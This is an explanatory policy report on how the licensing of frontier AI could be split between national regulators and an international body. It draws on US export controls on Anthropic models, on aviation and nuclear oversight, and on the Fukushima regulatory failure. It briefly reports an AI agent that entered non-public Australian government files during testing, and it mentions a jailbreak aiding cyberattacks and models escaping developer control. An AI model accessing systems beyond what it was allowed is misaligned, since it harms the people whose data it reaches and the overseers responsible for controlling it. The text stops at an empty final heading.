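# Dividing the licensing of frontier AI between national regulators and an international body

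## What does it mean to divide the power to license frontier AI?

Under frontier AI licensing, a developer needs permission from a public authority before it may train or release one of the most capable AI models. A national regulator or an international body could give that permission, or the two could share the work. No international body licenses AI today. States have tried comparable divisions in banking, data protection, aviation, nuclear safety and deep-sea mining, and the European Union has one for the supervision of AI. Most of the evidence on how shared licensing would work therefore comes from related fields.

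The argument for sharing the decision is that the state with legal power over a developer often depends on that developer for tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, while a badly controlled model can harm people anywhere. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) belonging to the American company OpenAI had got into non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* An Australian government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. But frontier models also matter to a country's economy and armed forces, so a government that lets foreign officials examine or refuse them loses some control over both, and may have to show its companies' secrets to rivals.

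### The basic terms

A *licence* is permission from a public authority that a developer must have before it may train or release a model. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model that qualified last year may no longer qualify today. A *training run* is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Engineers often measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

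The *home state* is the state with legal authority over the developer, usually where the company has its seat. A *host state* is a state where people use a model made elsewhere, or where such a model does harm. In the Medicare case, the United States was the home state and Australia the host. An *international body* would be an organisation that states create to set rules for licences, check licences or decide on them.

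Three more terms help describe what can go wrong. A *national champion* is a company whose success the home government treats as a national interest. *Rubber-stamping* means approving an application without a real examination or a real chance of refusal. *Forbearance* means that a regulator chooses not to use its powers when the facts would justify using them, for instance by leaving a licence in place after a serious accident.

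A licence can attach to a company, a training run or the release of a finished model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework, which would require American AI companies to obtain a charter, much as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would apply earlier, during development. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license laboratories and authorise advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

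The stage at which a licence is required matters a good deal for safety. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal during testing, before any customer had the system, so a licence for release would have come too late. A licence for training, or for the company as a whole, could at least have set conditions on how OpenAI ran its tests.

Under a licence, a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it. A law that lets the government block a release but does not require its approval may look like a licence, but it is not one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sent Congress a draft bill of this kind. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could stop a release, by asking a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people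 killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Federico Fusco, a legal scholar whose paper Biometric Update summarises, argues against a licensing regime. He would have developers notify a regulator in confidence, and he would add duties only where there is both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, partly because broad requirements before release would burden small developers and delay legitimate security research.

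### Licensing as eight steps

Licensing frontier AI involves at least eight separate jobs, and either national regulators or an international body can do each of them.

| Step | A state could... | An international body could... |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | write safety requirements into its own law | adopt one text for all its members |
| Receive the application | take the developer's file at a national office | take the file directly, or from the home state |
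| Examine the evidence | test the model with its own evaluators | send its own evaluators, or reread the national report |
| Decide | let a regulator or minister grant or refuse | let a board or a vote of members grant or refuse |
| Attach conditions | limit release to named customers | limit release to states with adequate security |
| Monitor | inspect laboratories and data centres | inspect them itself, or audit the national inspectors |
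| Suspend | order the developer to switch the model off | withdraw the licence and oblige members to enforce that |
| Hear appeals | send disputes to its courts | send disputes to a tribunal or review panel |

The fourth step gets most of the attention, but it may not hold most of the power. If an international board decides based on a file that the home regulator compiled, it can refuse only because of something in that file, and a regulator that wants an approval can leave out tests with unfavorable results. Vague standards also leave power with national regulators. If the agreed text requires only "adequate safeguards", the national regulator that applies it decides what counts as adequate. A precise pass mark on a named test would remove much of that discretion.

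Suspension differs from the other powers because someone has to carry it out. An international body has no police and no courts with power over a data centre in California or Hangzhou, so its order to switch off a model works only if a state enforces it. Appeals raise the problem of who may bring them. Developers appeal against refusals but not against lax approvals, so a system that hears only applicants will never correct a regulator for being too lenient. Letting host states appeal would allow those approvals to be challenged.

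### Ways of dividing the work

Most of the designs that states have used in other fields, or that writers have proposed for AI, are variations on a short list.

- Under *jurisdictional certification*, an international body certifies a state's regulatory system and leaves individual companies and models to that state.
- *Minimum standards* are internationally agreed requirements that every national licence must meet and may exceed.
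- With *mutual recognition*, states agree to treat each other's licences as valid on their own territory.
- A *lead regulator* is the one national authority that handles a company's case on behalf of all participating states.
- A *significance test* is a set of criteria that sends the largest or riskiest cases to the central body and leaves the rest to national authorities.
- *Dual-key approval* means that an activity may start only if a national and an international authority both approve it.
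- A *sponsoring state* vouches for a private operator before an international body and must supervise it, usually under a duty of *due diligence*, which requires proper efforts to prevent harm but does not guarantee that no harm occurs.
- An *override* is a power of the international body to replace, suspend or take over a national decision.

States can combine these arrangements. Minimum standards fit well with mutual recognition, for instance, since few governments would accept a foreign licence without knowing what it required.

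### Two tests

One test of any such design is what control a state keeps. A state might be able to refuse a model that the international body would accept, approve one that the body would refuse, act overnight in an emergency, or keep its developers' technical secrets from foreign officials. A treaty could grant some of these powers without the others. Home and host states will also care about different powers. Barbados, for example, has no frontier developer to protect. In November 2026 its prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked that governments buying an AI system have the right, as a condition of purchase, to stop it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

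The other test is what prevents rubber-stamping. It helps to look for a person or office that gains nothing from the approval, and to ask whether that office sees the real evidence and whether its refusal has any effect. An outside reviewer who can read the file but can't refuse the license may still embarrass a careless regulator if somebody publishes the review. That check is weaker than a veto, but the home state gives up less.

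The tests conflict for the home state, because any check on its approvals limits its control. For host states, the same rule can satisfy both. If Australia may refuse an American model, Australia gains control, and the American regulator has a reason to be careful, since a sloppy approval could cause the developer to lose access to the Australian market.

### The United States in June 2026

Only national governments now have the power to license frontier AI, and they have written little of it into law. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models but doesn't license them. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The US Commerce Department has come closest to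 licensing frontier AI so far, through export controls.

On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. From that evening Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two products share one underlying model, with Fable 5 released to the public and Mythos 5 given to a smaller group with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days.

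The department acted on a tip from Amazon's chief executive, who told officials that a researcher at Amazon believed they had found a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, that could help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the technique was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It's hard for an outsider to judge between the two accounts because the department did not publish its letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned a few days later that almost everything on the public record was second-hand.

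On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

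The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown describe what seems to be the same case without naming the company. The developer announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government and would, at officials' request, release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases".

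ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and the label seems fair. Twice within a month, a company with a finished model could not offer it widely until officials were satisfied. Hoefer explains how such a scheme can arise without anyone designing it. Each enforcement decision sets a precedent, and together the precedents start to work like a rule that never went out for public comment.

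As a licensing system, it had large gaps. Commerce published no standard and invited no applications. It did examine evidence, but in private. It attached conditions through the list of trusted partners, and it could impose a suspension within hours. Appeals could go only to the ordinary courts, where an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce's legal authority was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out on Mondaq that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of the technology, is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access.

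By the first test, the home state, the United States, kept all of the licensing power. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the US government issued the order, granted the exemptions and gave the approval. Users in every host state lost access to the models, and their governments had no say in the decision.

The second test gives a less clear result. A government that shuts down a leading American company's newest product for 18 days is not rubber-stamping, and the episode should count against the idea that home states are always lenient with their own top companies. The approval is harder to interpret, because Lutnick presented it as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the department would have been willing to refuse again. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able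 to block unsafe releases, but had asked for it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The White House commitment

The administration took a softer line on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord has four layers. Each company promises to run internal controls during development and deployment, have an internal team verify that they work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

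The commitment is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. In terms of the eight steps, the companies examine and monitor themselves with paid outside help, and no public authority decides anything. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it in many respects as a path towards self-regulation. The signatories did acknowledge that legislators might later turn the measures into law.

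Congress may go further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The November elections then gave Democrats, some of whom want outright licensing, majorities in both houses of the next Congress. But the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain because Trump is still president, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 1 December, it was still unclear what form the effort would take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

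### The leaders' call and the United Nations

Governments outside the United States and China have begun to ask for a share in these decisions. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models alongside the UN General Assembly. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

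The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. The Hindustan Times notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

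That institution would take the first of the eight steps and some part of examination and monitoring. The leaders do not say what states would decide once convened. Nor do they say, as some published treaty drafts do, who would grant or refuse a licence, or whether there should be licences at all. Mandatory testing alone is not licensing, because a developer could get a bad result and release the model anyway unless some authority could stop it. The lack of American and Chinese signatures matters at least as much as the missing details, because most frontier developers are based in those two countries. Their governments have the most control to give up and have not offered any.

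Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. He said the obstacle was mistrust between states, and suggested starting with comparable tests and incident reports. According to Biometric Update, such a convention would still have to settle whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluation and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

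On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He envisions compatible national approaches rather than one model for all, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. In a video message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Host states could impose that condition without Washington's or Beijing's consent, provided their markets are large enough that developers would not want to lose them.

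UN members disagree even about the UN's role as a place for discussion. In late November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, over American and European objections, to approve a Russian-drafted resolution affirming the UN's part in bringing countries together on non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. The Assembly has also planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

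## Can an international body certify states and leave the licences to them?

Aviation already divides the work this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum safety standards and audits governments against them, while national authorities license the pilots and airlines. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose the same arrangement for AI, which they call jurisdictional certification.

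The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because private companies lead the field and arms control tends to be slow. But a government could then take a project out of the scheme by putting it under military command.

### From standards to trade bars

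The scheme would work in six steps.

1. States create an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agree on minimum standards for national oversight of AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator, which grants or refuses licences.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks whether the law contains the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it.
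5. Certified states bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting AI chips to those states.
6. After some time, the IAIO may make these trade bars a condition of certification.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could, for example, require national licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Before a training run above a set size, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would send its regulator details of the training method, data and hardware. A data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, so a developer without a licence would struggle to find anywhere to train.

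The trade bars give the certificate its value, because a state without one loses customers and perhaps chips. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve what their drafters intended. But the import bar would apply to any product developed with the help of AI from an uncertified state, which could include car parts as well as chatbots. Customs officials can tell where an aircraft comes from, but it's hard to see how they would check which model helped an engineer design a car part, because the part carries no trace of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Barring paid access to a foreign company's model looks workable, but barring a model that anyone can download probably isn't.

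Making enforcement a condition of certification addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state would rather leave it to the others. Under the sixth step, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and members could avoid enforcing the rules only by changing them together. This would make the agreement harder for states to join. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a state with a key market left, others might follow.

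### Why foreign inspectors would stay out of the laboratories

Some tests of a frontier model require access to its internal workings or its training environment. An inspector with that access could learn algorithms, ways of preparing data and other secrets that rival companies and governments want, and hackers could steal the inspector's notes. Trager and colleagues think leaks would be likely if an international body examined the most advanced companies, so they want the national regulator to act as a "firewall" between the laboratory and the IAIO. They also expect a national regulator to respond faster than the IAIO would when a company breaks the rules.

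The firewall would not protect everything, because setting standards requires technical knowledge. To choose a sensible FLOP threshold, for example, the IAIO has to know what capabilities developers can now get from a given amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. States can share national intelligence privately with its director general and a few staff, and the staff sign nondisclosure agreements. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without giving the technical reason for it, but the other members would have less reason to agree.

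Smaller states may be unable to afford a capable regulator, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them. Its staff would do the technical work at a state's request, and the state would impose any penalties. This would save the state the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and securing its computers.

International certification could also make a state's oversight more believable. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to an elevator company's, which are more credible than an inspection by the owner of the house. The comparison raises a difficulty for the rest of their design, because the United States and China would inspect their own AI companies. Trager and colleagues mention making trade access depend on outside monitoring of companies, but they expect this to be controversial and worry that it would make the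 IAIO's certificate less attractive.

### The trade-law objection

A rule that admits products from some countries and bars them from others looks like the discrimination that trade treaties forbid. Trager and colleagues answer that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let states restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary or a disguised way to shield local companies. The agreements also let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security, and they favour technical rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

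A state defending such a bar may still have to show that it passes the WTO's necessity test. A panel would ask how important the public interest is, how much the bar contributes to it, how severely the bar restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bars would probably pass if they really reduced the risks.

That seems right for a ban on the models themselves. It is less convincing for car parts, because the exporter could argue that the importing country should just test the part. The defence would also be weaker if the standards came from a small group of allies, which is how Trager and colleagues think the scheme may have to start.

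### An agency that watches training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes involving the international body more closely in individual projects. The plan also begins with national law. Companies would first notify their government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need the regulator's approval before they started. Belfield compares this to the approval governments already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. After independent tests, the regulator could also decide whether the developer may release the model.

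An International AI Agency would help states align these national systems and would then monitor them. It could begin by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it might send cryptographic challenges to chips in a data centre, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Eventually, inspectors might visit the largest data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield treats such visits as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

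The main penalty in Belfield's plan is the loss of chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state that failed the agency's checks. Stockpiling would not help for long because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Only a few countries would have to cooperate, since he says the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

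Belfield describes his plan as differing in degree from that of Trager and colleagues. Their organisation would mostly certify jurisdictions, while his would also monitor companies and computing facilities. Neither would grant or refuse individual licences. His plan also depends more on computing power remaining the main source of progress. He accepts that the case for it would be weaker if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training over many small sites.

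He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to the chip controls. Such a group could agree more quickly, but it would have no inspectors in China, one of the two countries that matter most.

### What auditors measure in aviation and finance

ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements", which run from legislation and qualified staff to licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. Auditors used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024 and marked each applicable one satisfactory or not satisfactory. The state's score is

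effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

The average score across 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. It reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Individual states' scores can rise much faster. Omobola reported in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard that Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a 2026 mission in which ICAO checked the country's corrections.

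Among the repeat audits of the past decade, ICAO counted 50 that raised a state's score and 39 that lowered it, by about 15 points on average. This suggests that auditors don't simply reward states for taking part. The audits' effect on safety is less clear. Fatal accidents have declined since the programme began, but ICAO itself attributes part of the decline to better technology and other safety measures.

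The most serious result is a *significant safety concern*. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that companies follow ICAO's standards, not necessarily that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO sends the technical details to all its members, and each decides what to do. ICAO (2025) reported nine unresolved concerns at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

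ICAO can't ground an airline, so the commercial pressure comes from governments with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries itself, placing those whose oversight meets ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Trager and colleagues note that the FAA can bar the airlines of a country that fails, and that China and the European Union have adopted related policies. Because the FAA rates the country, a well-run airline can suffer for its regulator's faults, which gives it a reason to press its government for stricter oversight. AI developers might do the same if they could lose foreign customers because their national regulator was weak.

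The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In its mutual evaluations, experts from other countries assess a state's laws and how well they work. FATF can warn banks and governments elsewhere about a state with weak controls by placing it on a "grey list" or, in worse cases, a "black list". According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries that complied with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime the increased compliance prevented.

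### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a model is worth 10 to its home state, counting tax revenue, jobs and other advantages, and does 30 of harm worldwide, measured in the same units. If 6 of that harm falls at home, the state still gains 4 by approving it. Now suppose that auditors may discover the bad approval and that the state then loses its certificate. A government that cares only about its own gains will refuse the model only if

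chance of detection × penalty > 4.

If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be above 80, or more than eight times what the model is worth to the state. If the chance is 50%, a penalty just above 8 is enough.

An audit of a whole regulatory system would probably miss a single bad licence, because the auditors spend most of their time on laws, staff and procedures. Trager and colleagues' scheme compensates with a very large penalty, since a decertified state could lose export markets for all its AI at once. Belfield adds closer monitoring, which makes an unlicensed training run easier to detect. It would do less to expose a bad licence, because data from the chips can show that a run took place but not whether the regulator should have approved it.

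The penalty also deters only if other member states impose it. If auditors detect 5% of bad approvals and those states act on a quarter of the findings, the chance that a bad approval is punished is 1.25%, and the penalty has to exceed 320.

### Are the largest AI states too important to decertify?

Most members would lose very little by decertifying a country with no important AI companies, but decertifying the United States would force them to give up models that their hospitals, banks and software companies use every day. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, its customers could turn to other American models. A full import bar would remove that option, and the customers' own governments would be responsible. A ban on chip exports would put little pressure on the United States, because so much of the chip industry is American. China has less to lose from such a ban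 because it has faced American chip controls since 2022, and a promise to loosen those controls might influence it more than a threat to tighten them.

An international audit body can publicly fail a powerful government. ICAO listed Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, among the states with unresolved aviation safety concerns. But many Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so the finding had little effect on them. This case is therefore weak evidence that states would cut themselves off from a supplier they depend on.

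Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This could persuade those states to join, but it would also give them more influence over any decision to decertify them.

A smaller penalty might work better because other states would be more willing to use it. FATF's two lists let it warn a state before it applies the harsher label. The IAIO could likewise withdraw certification for new models only. Hospitals could keep the systems they already had, but the developer would lose foreign markets for its next product. If the home state lost 20 as a result in the example above, the chance of detection and punishment would need to be above 20%. That is demanding, but it may be easier to achieve than making a penalty of 80 believable.

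A powerful state could also avoid a bad result by putting off the audit. States got ten of ICAO's safety audits and related activities postponed between 2022 and 2024. Seven more were postponed in 2025, when ICAO carried out only 20 activities, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). The problem was worse in ICAO's separate security audits, where states asked to postpone about 30%. If an AI certificate expired without a new audit, a state that delayed the audit could lose its certification. Serkan Simitcioglu, who oversees the safety audits, said in July 2026 that ICAO needed to explore time limits for old results, though it had made no formal decision.

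### Can a state pass on paper?

A government can pass a good law much faster than it can build a regulator to enforce it, as ICAO's results show. The table compares the 2024 average scores for ICAO's Western and Central African region with the world averages on five of the eight critical elements.

| Element of oversight | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
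| Primary legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

The last row covers what a state does once it knows about a problem, including enforcement. It is the table's closest measure of forbearance, and its world average rose by only two points in ten years. In Western and Central Africa, legislation scores above the world average, while the score for resolving safety issues is less than half as high. The figures show that good legislation doesn't reliably predict what happens after an inspector finds a fault. They don't prove that regulators are deliberately lenient, because poverty and a shortage of inspectors may explain much of the low score.

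Auditors know about this problem. FATF assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as the laws. ICAO calculates separate scores for licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues, and in 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a safety process makes a difference in practice or exists only on paper. But every question counts equally in ICAO's overall score, so a state can raise its total by improving its laws while its enforcement stays weak. An AI certificate could instead require a minimum score for each element, so that good laws could not make up for weak enforcement.

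With AI, the firewall that makes certification acceptable to the United States or China also makes lax approvals harder to find. A regulator could employ excellent staff, follow every procedure and still approve every model its government wanted approved. To notice that, an auditor would have to look at the evidence behind particular licences, much of which the firewall is meant to keep inside the home state.

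The IAIO could avoid some of this by testing the regulator. It might give the regulator's evaluators a model whose makers had hidden a dangerous ability in it, and see whether they found it. It could also ask the regulator to run an agreed test on a licensed model and hand over only the score. Neither test would require the developer to reveal how it trained its model. But these tests measure skill, and a regulator under political pressure may find a danger and approve the model anyway. To catch that, auditors would need to compare test results with licence decisions, so the home state would have to let them see both.

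## Does peer review keep national nuclear regulators strict?

Nuclear safety is left more to individual states than aviation safety is. National regulators license reactors without needing approval from an international body, and a state that approves an unsafe reactor has no international certificate that could be withdrawn. Officials from other countries read each government's safety reports every three years and, if the government invites them, visit the regulator and give advice. The nuclear record therefore helps show how much outside criticism can achieve when the critics can't refuse a licence.

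### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

States adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) in response to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 7 requires each party to run a licensing system, ban the operation of plants without a licence, inspect plants and enforce the terms of their licences. Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with enough authority, skill, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

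The parties agreed on broad principles, so each state still writes its own detailed standards. The IAEA publishes technical standards, but these are voluntary (Hibbs 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). Under Article 17, a state that plans a new plant must consult nearby parties that the plant is likely to affect, but they cannot veto it. If they ask, the state must also give them the information they need to judge the danger for themselves.

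Before each review meeting, every party must also report to the others on how it has carried out its duties. The other parties send questions and discuss the answers. Meetings may be no more than three years apart. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish a summary that they have all agreed on.

The convention has no penalties. If two parties disagree about what it requires, Article 29 obliges them only to consult each other at a meeting. According to Hibbs, the pressure comes from many parties raising the same concern about a country, which signals to its government that something may need to change.

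### How a review mission works

The IAEA also organises visits to national regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), but only at the state's request. The team consists mostly of senior regulators from other countries, with a few IAEA staff. The first visit to Japan, in June 2007, lasted six days and involved ten outside experts from nine countries, including China, the United States and South Korea.

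In an IAEA peer review, the regulator first assesses itself against the agency's standards. The reviewers then read its documents, interview its staff and watch some of its work, such as an inspection at a power plant. They examine the law, the regulator's independence and staffing, and how it licenses, inspects and enforces. They don't repeat a reactor's safety analysis or decide whether the reactor should have received a licence. The host state chooses the scope of the review. In 2007, for example, Japan asked for a review of power plant safety and left out radiation protection.

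At the end, the team gives the government a report with recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. Governments often publish these reports but don't have to. A follow-up mission can later check what the state has done about the advice, but again only if the state asks for one.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. It also warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive. This makes it hard for a review to shame a weak regulator the way a low score in an ICAO aviation audit can.

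### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

In 2007 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. As a second check, a separate Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed NISA's work on licences and could send recommendations to the minister, who had to consider them.

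The reviewers knew all this and noted that the law told the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. They judged NISA to be "effectively independent" of the energy agency, but suggested that future legislation could make this clearer. Their formal recommendation on the structure was to clarify which jobs belonged to NISA and which to the Nuclear Safety Commission. They also praised Japan for steadily improving its legal framework.

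After the accident, another IAEA team advised Japan to make sure its regulator was independent "in all circumstances". The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007. That seems too generous to the 2007 team, which had mostly accepted the arrangement. The reviewers may have had stronger doubts and softened them out of politeness, but their report gives no sign of that.

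Japan did not invite a follow-up mission before the Fukushima accident. The government declared in its 2010 report to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), quoted by Hibbs, that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS".

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave nearby towns, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). The regulators and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The commission also found that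 regulators had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked the operators to write the justification for this.

That last finding is a near-exact case of rubber-stamping, since the companies supplied the reasons for their own exemption. The Nuclear Safety Commission's second review of licences didn't prevent it, and the parliamentary commission criticised both bodies. Hibbs thinks Japan probably failed to uphold Article 8, on the regulator's independence, and Article 17, on choosing safe sites. But the other parties couldn't have made Japan comply even if they had noticed in time.

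### Did Japan follow the advice later?

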